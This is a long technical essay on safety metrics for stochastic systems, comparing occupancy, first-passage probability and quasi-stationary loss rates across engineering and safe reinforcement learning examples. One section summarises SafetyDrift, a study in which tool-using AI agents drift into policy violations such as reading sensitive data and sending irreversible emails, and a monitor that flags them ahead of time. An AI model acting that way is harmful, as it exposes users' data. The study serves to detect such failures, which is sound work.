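This measure's weakness is that the deadline may come very early. With γ = 0.99, half of the deadlines fall before step 69, and a failure that is certain to happen at step 1,000 has a discounted occupancy of only 0.004%. A machine with a hazard of 0.0001 per step satisfies a limit of δ = 1%, yet it has a 63% chance of failing within 10,000 steps. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the same machine's discounted occupancy from 0.98% to 50%. Designers often choose γ to make learning stable or to express impatience about reward, but in a model like this, that choice also sets the period over which the system has to be safe.

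Paternain and colleagues begin with the requirement that the agent stay in the safe set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. They replace it with a limit on average or discounted occupancy because standard learning algorithms can optimise sums of this kind. They recognise that this limit is weaker and add a safety margin that restores the guarantee up to a chosen horizon.

### How long a repair takes

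Few failures are either over in a step or permanent. Suppose that a working system fails with hazard h and that repairs take D steps on average. The mean up time is then 1/h, so by the availability formula the long-run fraction of time unsafe is

D / (1/h + D) = hD / (1 + hD).

The table gives this fraction for h = 0.0001, along with other measures for a system that starts in working order. The finite-horizon values assume that a repair succeeds with the same probability, 1/D, at each step.

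| Mean repair time D | Long-run fraction unsafe | Fraction unsafe, first 1,000 steps | Long-run failures per 10,000 steps | Chance of a first failure within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0089 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.50 | 63% |
| infinite | 1 | 0.048 | 0 | 63% |

The long-run fraction ranges from 0.0001 to 1, while the chance of a first failure stays the same. The formulas in *Matrix asymptotic calculus for plug-in maximum likelihood estimators in finite Markov chains* (2026) show why. The formulas for reliability and mean time to failure contain only the starting distribution and the transition probabilities among working states, whereas the formula for availability contains the whole transition matrix, including the repair rows.

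How irreversible a failure is depends on the time horizon. Over the first 1,000 steps, a system that takes 10,000 steps to repair is unsafe 4.7% of the time, and one that nobody can repair is unsafe 4.8% of the time. An owner who plans only 1,000 steps ahead can treat both failures as permanent, although in the long run the systems are unsafe 50% and 100% of the time.

Long-run occupancy also becomes less sensitive to prevention as repairs get slower. A 1% cut in the hazard lowers occupancy by about 1/(1 + hD)%. That is almost the full 1% when D is 1, 0.5% when D is 10,000, and zero when D is infinite. An engineer who used this fraction to allocate a budget would see the least benefit from prevention in the systems that are hardest to repair.

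Counting failures instead of time distorts the metric differently. The number of failures per 10,000 steps falls as repairs get slower, because a system that is already out cannot fail again. If the owner pays a fixed penalty for each failure and nothing for the time out, slower repairs reduce the total penalty. With no repairs, the long-run failure rate is zero, as it is for the dam.

### Buildings that collapse

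*A Generalized Framework for Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering* (Nardin, Marelli and colleagues, 2026) models a building as a continuous-time Markov chain with three states, undamaged, damaged and collapsed. Earthquakes push the building towards collapse at rates that depend on its current state. Repairs return it from damaged to undamaged, but collapse is permanent.

The stationary distribution of this chain assigns probability 1 to the collapsed state. Nardin and colleagues conclude that it "provides no insight" into the building's operational life, and they calculate probabilities at fixed dates instead. They apply the model to a three-storey steel frame with diagonal bracing and to a version of it on sliding bearings (base isolation), using the seismic hazard of L'Aquila in central Italy.

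| Building and median repair time | Damaged at 50 years | Collapsed at 50 years | Collapsed at 100 years | Collapsed in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| braced, 30 days | 1% | 18% | 33% | 100% |
| braced, 365 days | 8% | 19% | 35% | 100% |
| isolated, 1 day | 0% | 1% | 5% | 100% |
| isolated, 50 days | 0% | 2% | 5% | 100% |

Collapse becomes the braced frame's most likely condition after roughly 150 years, whereas the isolated frame does not reach that point within 475 years. Nardin and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gap is only illustrative. They obtained the isolated frame's damage probabilities by shifting the braced frame's according to engineering judgement, and the braced frame was a shaking-table test structure that was not designed for a long life.

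When the median repair takes a year instead of a month, the braced frame is much more likely to be damaged at year 50, but its chance of having collapsed rises by only one percentage point. It rises because a damaged building is more likely to collapse in the next earthquake. Faster repair reduces that risk but does little against earthquakes that destroy an undamaged building outright.

Nardin and colleagues therefore report two numbers. One is the probability of collapse within a stated period. The other is an occupancy, the fraction of time a building spends damaged, calculated only for buildings still standing at the end. For the braced frame over 50 years, this fraction is 0.6% with fast repairs and 6.9% with slow ones. Calculated this way, the fraction is a useful measure of disruption, while the probability measures the risk of collapse.

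The method they generalise treats damaging earthquakes as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant rate. They credit Armen Der Kiureghian with showing that this implicitly assumes the building returns to its original condition immediately after each event. The assumption doesn't affect the probability of a first collapse. At a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one event within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and a two-state chain with an absorbing collapse gives the same formula. But instant rebuilding makes D zero, so the long-run fraction of time in collapse is also zero, whatever the rate.

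### What resets do in a simulator

Reinforcement learning researchers build a similar renewal into their simulators. When a simulated robot falls over, the program usually returns it to the start and begins a new episode. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* treats the endless series of episodes as one long process. It proves that this process is irreducible over the states that the agent's policy can reach, assuming that episodes have a finite average length and that every restart follows the same probabilities. This holds because, from any state, the agent finishes its episode and restarts, and it can then reach any other reachable state within the next episode.

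Every policy therefore has a unique stationary distribution, even if its episodes end in failures that would be permanent outside the simulator. The same paper proves that the long-run average of any quantity is its expected total per episode divided by the mean episode length. If a failure of the three-state machine takes one step and ends the episode, the simulated machine is out for one step in 1,110, or 0.09% of the time, while the real one is out 100% of the time in the long run.

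If the hazard is constant, the simulated fraction equals h, even if the program cuts off every episode after a fixed number of steps, because the cut-off reduces the share of episodes that end in failure and the mean episode length in the same proportion. The simulated fraction can therefore be more useful than the true long-run fraction if an engineer reads it as a hazard, but it is misleading as a share of time. A robot that is "unsafe for 0.1% of steps" in such a simulator has a 63% chance of destroying itself within its first 1,000 steps in the real world.

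The figure also depends on incidental details of the program. If the simulator leaves the robot on the ground for 100 steps before the restart, the same 0.1% hazard produces an occupancy of about 9%. A cut-off on episode length can also hide a failure, since a bearing that wears out after 5,000 steps never fails in episodes of 1,000 steps.

During training in one of the paper's experiments, a simulated hopping robot's average episode grew to seven times its initial length. If every episode still ended in a fall, the fraction of steps spent fallen would drop to a seventh of its initial value, which would look like steady progress, while the share of episodes ending in a fall would stay at 100%. The first measure does reflect a real improvement, since the robot stays up for longer, but the second is closer to what the owner of a single fragile robot needs to know.

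The paper also questions the usual assumption that tasks without episodes are ergodic, because the states an ergodic system keeps returning to act as hidden restarts. Anyone who quotes a long-run fraction for a physical system should therefore be able to name the event that acts as the restart.

### When to call a failure irreversible

A system that is certain to recover eventually can still stay stuck for longer than anyone can wait. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) study failures that persist after their cause has gone. In their main example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients that get no answer within nine seconds resend the request, up to three times. If a burst of traffic fills the queue with 100 requests, a new request waits about ten seconds, so it times out and the client resends it.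 These retries keep the queue full, and the server spends its time on requests that have already timed out.

In a simulation of a server, traffic rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned to normal. The queue was still full 600 seconds later. Yet Alvaro and colleagues prove that their Markov model of such servers is ergodic, so a full queue eventually drains with probability one. In their model of this server, the expected recovery time rises sharply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests.

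The failure is mathematically reversible, but it is effectively permanent for a customer who needs an answer within ten minutes. The operator can end it by reducing incoming traffic to 8 requests a second, which soon clears the queue. The mean repair time D therefore depends on the operator's policy as well as on the server. Reducing the traffic would appear to have no effect if an engineer modelled the full queue as an absorbing state, and it would seem unnecessary if the engineer relied on ergodicity alone.

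The occupancy of a data leak depends on which states we count as unsafe. Suppose a company leaves a customer database open for an hour, somebody copies it, and the company then closes the gap. If the only unsafe state is "database open", the failure lasts an hour and its occupancy over a year is about 0.01%. If the unsafe set includes "records in a stranger's hands", the failure continues after the company closes the gap, because the company cannot recall every copy.

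Even then, the harm lasts longer for some records than for others. The company can make stolen passwords useless within a day by forcing customers to change them, and banks can replace stolen card numbers within a few weeks, but nobody can replace a date of birth or a medical history. Even for a single leak, one occupancy figure for "leaked records" would therefore mix repair times that can range from a day to a lifetime. Treating each kind of record as a separate failure with its own D is more informative.

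## The probability of failing at least once within a horizon

The probability of failing at least once within a horizon T is the first-passage probability P(τ ≤ T). The first-passage time τ, or hitting time, is the first step at which the system is in the unsafe set U, and is infinite if the system never reaches U. In the earlier table of repair times, the first-passage probability for a horizon of 10,000 steps was 63% however long a repair took.

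### Bounds from occupancy

Occupancy limits this probability from both sides. Let K be the number of unsafe steps among steps 0 to T, and let O be the expected occupancy over those T + 1 steps, so that O = E[K]/(T + 1). Let F be 1 if the run has at least one unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Then in every run

K/(T + 1) ≤ F ≤ K.

If K is 0, all three terms are 0. If K is 1 or more, F is 1, the left side is at most 1 and the right side is at least 1. The expected value of F is P(τ ≤ T), so taking expectations gives

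O ≤ P(τ ≤ T) ≤ (T + 1) × O.

The proof does not need the Markov property or ergodicity, so the bounds hold for any process, with or without repairs.

The lower bound is exact when every run is either unsafe throughout or safe throughout. A satellite that either arrives in orbit dead or works for its whole mission is an example. The upper bound is exact when no run has more than one unsafe step, as with the dam whose flood wave passes in a single step. Between these extremes, the answer depends on how many unsafe steps a typical bad run contains:

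P(τ ≤ T) = (T + 1) × O / E[K | K ≥ 1].

The power supply and the machine from the three-state example show how much this denominator can vary. Over 1,000 steps starting from normal, each has a 59% chance of dropping out at least once. Occupancy over that period is 0.1% for the supply and 34% for the machine, because a supply that drops out at least once spends an average of 1.7 of those steps out, while a machine that does so spends about 570.

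For T = 999 and an occupancy of 0.1%, the probability of failing at least once lies between 0.1% and 100%, so we can infer almost nothing about the risk from the occupancy. The occupancy becomes informative only when it is small compared with 1/(T + 1). With the same T and an occupancy of 0.001%, the probability lies between 0.001% and 1%.

### Three systems over 1,000 steps

Suppose system A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe at each step, independently of its past. System B is unsafe for the same fraction of steps in the long run, but it alternates between safe spells averaging 999,000 steps and unsafe spells averaging 1,000, with a constant chance per step of leaving each. System C is like A, but with a chance of 1 in 10,000. All three start in a safe state.

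| System | Long-run occupancy | Fails within 1,000 steps | Within 10,000 steps | Within 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| C | 0.01% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |

Over 1,000 steps, A is about 630 times as likely to fail as B, although they have the same long-run occupancy. C is 95 times as likely to fail as B, although its occupancy is a tenth of B's. An engineer who ranked the systems by long-run occupancy would rate C the safest and treat A and B as equals.

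The reversal remains when occupancy is measured over a finite horizon. Over its first 1,000 steps, B has an occupancy of 0.037%. This is lower than its long-run figure because B starts safe, but it is still nearly four times C's.

Which system is better depends on the harm a failure does. If each unsafe step adds to the harm, the owner should prefer C, which has 100 unsafe steps in a million, compared with B's 1,000. If the first unsafe step destroys something irreplaceable, the owner should prefer B at every horizon, even though A and C would have recovered at the next step.

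### Kac's theorem and the time between failures

A and B have the same occupancy, so they have the same mean return time to U. The mean return time to a single state x is 1/π(x), and a theorem that Mark Kac published in 1947 extends this rule to sets such as U. Carnegie Mellon University's *Random Times and Their Properties* proves the theorem for any stationary process in discrete time, meaning one whose probabilities do not depend on when we start observing it.

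The proof can be short. Let wₙ be the probability that the process is outside U for n steps in a row, with w₀ = 1. Because the process is stationary, the probability that it is in U now and outside for the next n steps is wₙ − wₙ₊₁. Adding these probabilities over all n gives π(U) times the mean return time, and the sum telescopes:

π(U) × mean return time = (w₀ − w₁) + (w₁ − w₂) + … = 1 − lim wₙ.

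The mean return time is therefore 1/π(U) if and only if wₙ tends to zero, which means that the process cannot stay outside U for ever. Carnegie Mellon University gives a chain with two separate components as an example of a process that can. Suppose that half of a fleet can never fail and the other half is unsafe 0.2% of the time. The occupancy for a randomly chosen unit is 0.1%, so 1/π(U) is 1,000 steps, but the mean return time is 500 steps.

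The condition holds for A and B, and both have a mean return time of 1,000 steps. In A, the returns are spread out. In B, the mean combines two very different cases. 999 returns in 1,000 take a single step, because the system is still in the same unsafe spell, and the remaining one takes 999,001 steps on average.

To estimate the risk of a first failure, we need the time between separate visits to U. *Time of appearance of a large gap* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the mean time between successive exits is the reciprocal of the stationary exit rate. On average, B leaves its unsafe state once every million steps, and A once every 1,001.

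Kac's theorem also applies to the machine once it has settled into its stationary distribution, but the result doesn't show how long the machine worked before it failed. Since π(out) is 1, the mean return time to "out" is one step, which only reflects that a failed machine is still failed at the next step.

### The clumping heuristic

Aldous (1989), in *Markov Chain Hitting Times*, uses a heuristic to estimate how long a chain takes to reach a rarely visited set when its stationary distribution is known but its step-by-step behaviour is hard to calculate. This is the Poisson clumping heuristic. It treats unsafe steps as arriving in clumps, and the clumps as arriving independently at a constant rate. Occupancy is then the rate of clumps multiplied by the mean number of unsafe steps in each. If each clump is a single visit, the hazard is

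h ≈ π(U) / mean length of an unsafe visit,

and the probability of at least one failure in T steps is about 1 − e^(−hT). This gives a hazard of about 0.001 for A, 0.000001 for B and 0.0001 for C, which explains the pattern in the table. For the power supply, π(out) is 0.001 and a drop-out lasts 1.11 steps on average, so h is about 0.0009. The estimated chance of a drop-out within 1,000 steps is 59.3%, and the exact value is 59.4%.

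The formula needs a correction when visits come in clumps. A loose contact might cut the power for one step, restore it for one step and repeat this ten times before settling. Each visit to U lasts one step, but the clump contains ten unsafe steps. If the occupancy is 0.1%, dividing it by the visit length gives a 63% chance of failure within 1,000 steps, while dividing it by the clump size gives about 10%. In the examples of *Clustering indices and decay of correlations in non-Markovian models* (2018), cluster size equals the length of a stay only when cluster size has a geometric distribution.

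Keller (2012), in *Rare events, exponential hitting times and extremal indices via spectral perturbation*, gives a rigorous version for chaotic dynamical systems. As the set shrinks, the hazard divided by the set's stationary probability tends to a constant θ between 0 and 1, called the extremal index. For each number of steps, the probability that a system in the set first returns after exactly that many steps also tends to a limit as the set shrinks, and θ is 1 minus the sum of these limits.

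By Kac's theorem, these return probabilities add up to 1 for any fixed set. But as the set becomes rarer, the long returns take longer, and only the quick ones contribute to the limits. So θ is roughly the share of unsafe steps that no other unsafe step soon follows, or one divided by the mean clump size. It is about 0.001 for B, 0.9 for the power supply and almost 1 for A and C. *Extremal Index, Hitting Time Statistics and periodicity* (Freitas, Freitas and Todd, 2010) shows that in well-behaved chaotic systems, θ for small neighbourhoods of a point is below 1 exactly when the point is periodic. Clumps form there because a path that passes close to a periodic point tends to pass close to it again one period later.

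### When the approximation holds

Entries into U must be rare, and the system's state must become nearly independent of its past much faster than the system fails. A system that fails on every thousandth step has the same occupancy and visit length as A, but it is certain to fail within 1,000 steps. *On Exponential Limit Laws for Hitting Times of Rare Sets* (Glynn, 2011) proves that the time to reach a rarely visited set approaches an exponential distribution for a broad class of processes that repeatedly start afresh. The class includes positive recurrent Harris chains, the general-state-space counterpart of irreducible chains with finite mean return times.

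For reversible chains, which look the same whether we run them forwards or backwards, there is also a bound on the error. Berestycki, Hermon and Teyssier (2026), in *Stationary hitting times on vertex-transitive graphs*, restate a theorem of Aldous and Brown about a chain that starts from its stationary distribution. The theorem compares the chain's probability of surviving to time t with an exact exponential curve, whose mean is the expected time to failure from the long-run distribution among survivors. The chain's probability lies below the curve by a proportion of at least π(U) and at most

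relaxation time / mean time to failure.

The relaxation time measures how long the starting state continues to affect the chain. For B it is 999 steps, and the mean time to failure is 999,000 steps, so the upper limit on the error is 999/999,000, or 0.1%. The error is exactly 0.1%, because that is also π(U), the probability that B is already unsafe at a randomly timed start.

On a ring of points, a random walk takes about as long to forget its start as to reach a given point, so the bound is useless. On a three-dimensional grid that wraps around at the edges, with 100 points to a side, the bound is about 1/100, ignoring constants. Berestycki and colleagues prove a refinement that reduces it to about 1/10,000. Neither result covers the power supply, which is not reversible because it goes from normal to strained to out and never in reverse.

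An engineer can apply the heuristic to a permanent failure by imagining a repair. If the machine is given the same repairs as the power supply, its hazard is 0.0009. This is also its hazard without repairs, since a repair cannot affect the first failure. The imagined repair must return the machine to its usual working condition. If it always returned the machine to the strained state, failures would cluster and the visit length would no longer be the right divisor.

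### Limiting the probability directly

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) requires an agent to stay in the safe set at every step from 0 to T with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper compares this requirement with a limit of δ/(T + 1) on unsafe occupancy. Any policy that meets the occupancy limit also meets the probability requirement. The paper credits this result to earlier work, and it follows from the upper bound above. For T = 999 and δ = 0.01, the permitted occupancy is 0.001%, or an average of one unsafe step in 100 episodes of 1,000 steps.

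Meeting the probability requirement does not guarantee meeting the occupancy limit. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of failing permanently over those 1,000 steps, with a constant hazard. It meets the probability requirement, but its expected occupancy is about 0.5%, or 500 times the limit. To meet the limit, it would have to reduce its failure probability to about 0.002%. The occupancy limit is therefore most needlessly strict for permanent failures, where a probability requirement makes most sense.

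Wagener and colleagues remove this waste by assigning a cost of 1 only to the first unsafe step. Without discounting, the expected cost then equals the probability of failing at least once, so limiting it to δ is exactly the probability requirement. The state must record whether a failure has already happened, which an absorbing failure state already does.

Chen and colleagues also bound how much reward the stricter occupancy limit can cost. Let V be the best total reward under the probability requirement and V′ the best under the occupancy limit. If the agent can choose from all policies, then

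V′ ≤ V ≤ V′ + λδT/(T + 1),

where λ is the dual variable, the rate at which the best reward rises as the occupancy limit loosens. The left inequality holds because every policy allowed by the occupancy limit is also allowed by the probability requirement. For the right one, any policy with a failure probability of at most δ has an occupancy of at most δ, by the lower bound above. Its reward therefore cannot exceed the best reward under an occupancy limit of δ. Moving the limit from δ/(T + 1) to δ loosens it by δT/(T + 1), and each further bit of loosening gains no more than the first. If λ is 500 units of reward per unit of occupancy, T = 999 and δ = 0.01, the stricter limit costs at most five units. When safety is hard to achieve, λ can be large and the bound correspondingly weak.

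### Learning from whole episodes

The probability of staying safe throughout an episode is harder to learn from than a sum of costs. In the simplest formula Chen and colleagues derive, only entirely safe episodes contribute to the estimate of how to make the policy safer. Their second version uses a learned prediction of the chance of staying safe from each step onwards, so the steps before a failure also provide information.

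They tested both versions on a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the descent, with a target of 95% safe episodes. Averaged over ten training runs, with 200 test episodes each, the results were:

| Training method | Episodes safe throughout |
|---|---|
| no safety constraint | 84.3% |
| limit on cumulative cost | 89.0% |
| probability constraint, simple version | 93.3% |
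| probability constraint, with learned prediction | 95.3% |

Only the last method reached the target. A policy that kept its unsafe occupancy below δ/(T + 1) would have been safe in at least 95% of episodes. The method with a cumulative limit was safe in 89.0% of episodes, so it did not keep its unsafe occupancy that low.

In a simulated driving task from the Safety Gym benchmark, the safety score was 89.4% with a cumulative limit and 99.1% with the probability constraint, and the return was 7.9 and 14.6, respectively. In a similar task with a simpler robot, safety rose from 89.4% to 94.3% and return from 5.6 to 6.8. The two methods used different learning algorithms, so the type of constraint may not account for the whole difference. The results also varied widely between runs. In the driving task, the standard deviation of the safety score was 30 percentage points with the cumulative limit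 and two with the probability constraint.

### A humanoid and a drone

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extend a safe learning method to probability constraints and try it on physical robots. Their theory covers the probability constraint directly, but training with that constraint tended to stall, possibly because each episode gives only one safe-or-unsafe signal. They therefore train with a smoothed version of the occupancy limit δ/(T + 1).

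The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl. When squatting, for example, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. Its episodes lasted ten seconds at 50 decisions a second, or 500 steps, and δ was 0.1, so the permitted occupancy was 0.02%. The drone, a small Crazyflie, had to fly to changing targets while staying at least 0.1 metres from obstacles and the edge of the arena. Its episodes had 1,000 steps and δ was 0.05, so the permitted occupancy was 0.005%.

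Mestres and colleagues measured the share of simulated episodes with at least one violation, which estimates the first-passage probability. Across five training runs per task, their method had fewer violations than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, and earned comparable rewards. On the squatting task, PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well, but only with a suitable penalty weight, which is hard to know in advance. The learned policies then ran on the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles. The paper doesn't report the number of hardware trials, so readers can't estimate how often the policies fail on real robots.

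The formal guarantee does not explain this performance. The method discounts later costs, with γ = 0.99, so a violation near the end of an episode counts for very little. Mestres and colleagues prove that with discounting the failure probability is at most δκ, where

κ = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γ^T).

With κ at about 30 for the humanoid and about 2,300 for the drone, the bounds on the failure probability are 3.0 and 115. Since no probability exceeds 1, neither bound guarantees anything. Dividing the permitted occupancy by κ would restore the guarantee, but it would reduce the humanoid's limit from 0.02% to less than 0.001%. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety achieved in practice.

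A ten-second horizon is also much shorter than a robot's working life. If every ten-second episode had the maximum allowed probability of a violation and episodes were independent, the humanoid would have a 99.8% chance of at least one violation in ten minutes, and the drone a 95% chance. Those probabilities may be acceptable for a violation such as squatting too low, but not for a fatal collision.

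### Counting steps until absorption

When a model has only a few states, matrix algebra gives first-passage probabilities exactly. Make the unsafe states absorbing and let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among the remaining states. The entries of Qⁿ are the probabilities of being in each of those states after n steps without having failed. Adding them over all n gives the fundamental matrix

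N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. LibreTexts' *Mean First Passage Time for Ergodic Chains* explains that each entry of N is the expected number of steps in a state before absorption, and that the method also works for a chain that does return, if we treat the target as absorbing. For the power supply it gives

| Start | Steps in normal before first drop-out | Steps in strained |
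|---|---|---|
| normal | 1,100 | 10 |
| strained | 900 | 10 |

The first row adds up to 1,110 steps, the mean we found earlier. From the strained state, the supply still lasts 910 steps on average, because it usually recovers.

*SafetyDrift* applies this algebra to AI agents that use tools such as file systems and email. Its data are 357 records of agents, or traces, working on 40 simulated tasks. It classifies each step by the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone, and converts these into five risk levels. The estimated probabilities, from 285 of the traces, are:

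| From | safe | mild | elevated | critical | violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

With these rounded figures, an agent that starts at "safe" spends an average of 2.2 steps there, then 2.7 at "mild", 3.4 at "elevated" and 5.9 at "critical", so it lasts about 14 steps on average before a violation. An agent that starts at "mild" lasts about 11. One that starts at "elevated" or "critical" also lasts about 14, because both levels have the same 7% chance of a violation at each step.

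Multiplying N by the column of violation probabilities shows that a violation eventually occurs with probability 1 from every level. The five-step probabilities given earlier come from the fifth power of the transition matrix. The rounded matrix gives about 27% when starting from "safe".

A violation is certain in the model because the model has no state for an agent that finishes its task. Of the 357 traces, 171 ended without a violation. If the model had a second absorbing state for finished tasks, the probability of eventual violation would be closer to 52%, the share of traces that had one. *SafetyDrift* notes that agents normally complete their tasks and stop, and that the relevant horizon is the expected length of the task.

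The 52% is an average over very different kinds of work. All 100 traces of research and communication tasks contained a violation, compared with 80 of 100 in data handling, four of 90 in system administration and two of 67 in code debugging. The probability of a violation within five steps of reaching "mild" is 46.3% overall, but 85.1% in communication tasks and below 5% in the two technical categories. Pooling the categories also makes "mild" look more dangerous than "critical". According to the paper, this anomaly disappears within each category.

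The paper's definition of a violation probably contributes to the 100% rate in communication tasks. The labels depend mostly on which tools the agent uses, so an agent that reads sensitive data and then sends an email, which is irreversible, has committed a violation even if the email contains none of the data. In a task that requires reading customer records and emailing a summary, an agent that works carefully can receive the same label as one that leaks data.

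The data also contradict the assumption that the next risk level depends only on the present one. Using the last three levels raises the accuracy of next-step predictions from 75.3% to 83.6%. This matters less for a warning system. A monitor based on separate matrices for each category caught 94.7% of the violating traces in a test set of 72, an average of 3.7 steps ahead, with false alarms on 11.8% of the safe ones. A version that used the last two levels did equally well. These results do not confirm the five-step figures, because a monitor can rank risks correctly and still get their probabilities wrong.

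### Constant and declining hazards

Any constant hazard above zero leads to failure eventually, so over the whole future, first-passage probability does not distinguish a careful operator from a careless one. It may therefore seem to have the same weakness as long-run occupancy.

For most systems, a finite horizon solves the problem. A bridge has a design life, and a medical implant has a replacement date. Over 100 years, a hazard of one in a million per year gives a 0.01% chance of failure, while a hazard of 1% per year gives 63%. The horizon should cover the whole period for which failure would matter. A 1% limit on the probability of failure in each 1,000-step episode allows a probability of over 99.99% of failing at least once across 1,000 independent episodes. A designer would need to limit occupancy to one in 100 million to keep the total probability below 1% over those million steps.

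Some systems have no natural end date. For them, we can ask whether the hazards add up to a finite total. Let hₜ be the probability of failing at step t, given survival until then, and suppose that no hₜ equals 1. The probability of never failing is the product of all the factors 1 − hₜ. It satisfies

1 − Σ hₜ ≤ Π (1 − hₜ) ≤ e^(−Σ hₜ).

The right inequality holds because 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h). If the hazards sum to infinity, the right side is zero and failure is certain. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some step add up to less than one half, so a system that reaches that step has at least an even chance of never failing. The hazards in the earlier example, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, sum to 0.645. The bounds on the probability of never failing are therefore 35.5% and 52.5%, and the exact value is 50%.

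Suppose an operator faces a 1% hazard in the first year and halves it every year. The yearly hazards sum to 2%, and the probability of ever failing is just under 2%. If the hazard is instead 1% divided by the number of the year, it also tends to zero, but the sum is infinite and eventual failure is certain. The chance of failure is still only about 7% within 1,000 years, and it reaches 50% after roughly 10³⁰ years. The sum over any period that people can plan for therefore matters more than whether the infinite sum is finite.

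Keeping the total finite requires continual improvement, because a hazard that levels off above zero adds up to infinity. A falling failure rate in a fleet is not enough to show such improvement, since the rate can fall even when no unit becomes safer. If half of the units have a constant 2% hazard per year and the other half have none, the fleet's hazard is 1% in the first year and about 0.2% after a century, because most of the weaker units have failed.

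## The rate at which survivors are lost

If every system of a certain kind eventually fails for good, the probability of eventual failure and the long-run occupancy of the failed state are both 100% for all of them. The systems may still differ in the rate at which survivors fail. In many systems this rate settles to a constant, which we can calculate from the transition matrix.

The idea comes from the study of populations that are bound to die out. *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025) traces it to Wright's work on gene frequencies and Yaglom's on branching processes, and credits Bartlett with the term "quasi-stationary distribution". Méléard and Villemonais (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*, give the example of an endangered rattlesnake in Arizona. Biologists found that the statistics of some of its traits seemed to stabilise,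 although the standard models predict that any isolated population with limited resources will eventually die out.

### Deleting the failed state

Suppose a machine can be normal, strained or failed. From normal it becomes strained with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise stays normal. From strained it returns to normal with probability 0.2, fails with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays strained. Failure is permanent. If we delete the failed state's row and column from the transition matrix, this is left:

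| From | to normal | to strained |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| strained | 0.2 | 0.799 |

This is the matrix Q that gave the expected number of steps before absorption. Its second row adds up to 0.999, and the missing 0.001 is the chance of failing. Multiplying a distribution over the two working states by Q gives the probability of being in each of them one step later, and the total shrinks by the share that failed.

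The quasi-stationary distribution α is the one whose proportions survive this multiplication, so that αQ = λα for some number λ. In the language of matrices, λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q and α is its left eigenvector. Let s be the share of survivors that are strained. Of all survivors, 0.001s fail at the next step, so

λ = 1 − 0.001s.

The share in the normal state must shrink by the same factor, which gives

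0.99(1 − s) + 0.2s = λ(1 − s).

Substituting for λ gives 0.001s² − 0.211s + 0.01 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is s = 0.0474, so survivors are strained 4.74% of the time. This makes λ 0.9999526 and the loss rate, 1 − λ, 0.0000474 per step, or about one in 21,100.

A fleet that starts with these proportions keeps them among its survivors, so it loses the same fraction at every step and the probability of surviving t steps is exactly λᵗ. For a machine that starts in state i, the probability is

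P(τ > t) = vᵢλᵗ + (1 − vᵢ) × 0.789ᵗ,

where 0.789 is the other eigenvalue of Q. The factor vᵢ comes from the right eigenvector and measures the lasting effect of the start. It is 1.0002 for normal and 0.9955 for strained. The second term is negligible after about 20 steps. After 10,000 steps, 62.3% of the machines that started normal are still working, and 62.0% of those that started strained.

J. N. Darroch and Eugene Seneta proved in 1965 that any finite chain has a single quasi-stationary distribution if each working state can lead to every other before failure. They also proved that the distribution of survivors converges to it from any start if the chain does not cycle through its states with a fixed period. *Quasi-ergodic limits for finite absorbing Markov chains* (Colonius and Rasmussen, 2020) restates these results, and *Quasi-stationary distributions for discrete-state models* (van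 Doorn and Pollett, 2013) surveys the many extensions.

The loss rate converges along with the distribution of survivors. Méléard and Villemonais connect this with a puzzle in demography. In the 1930s, Greenwood and Irwin found cases where death rates levelled off with age, although demographers had long assumed that they rise exponentially. A Markov model produces such a plateau whenever its survivors settle into a fixed distribution over states of health, even if each individual's health tends to decline.

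### Many attempts before a failure

The constant rate also has a physical explanation. The example machine becomes strained after 100 normal steps on average, and each strained spell lasts about five steps. One spell in 201 ends in failure, and after the others the machine returns to normal and starts afresh. It therefore goes through an average of 201 cycles of about 105 steps each before failing, which again makes about 21,100 steps.

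Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotically exponential hitting times and metastability*, trace this argument to reliability theory. A system that soon returns to a good state can fail only if a single excursion from that state reaches failure. If each excursion has a tiny chance of doing so, the time to failure is close to exponentially distributed. Their own theorems give explicit error bounds and do not require the chain to be reversible, so they cover cases like the power supply, which Aldous and Brown's theorem excludes. The main requirement is that the mean time to failure be much longer than the mean time to return to a chosen reference state. For the example machine, the mean time to failure is 21,100 steps and the mean return time is at most five.

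### Time in a precursor state

Let r(i) be the probability that a machine in working state i fails at the next step. The loss rate is then

1 − λ = Σ α(i) r(i), summed over the working states.

In the example, only the strained state contributes to the loss rate, which is 0.0474 × 0.001 = 0.0000474 per step. The loss rate is therefore proportional to the share of time survivors spend in a precursor of failure, rather than in failure itself. If better cooling doubled the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.4, survivors would be strained 2.43% of the time. Their mean life would rise from 21,100 steps to about 41,100, but long-run occupancy of the failed state would stay at 100%.

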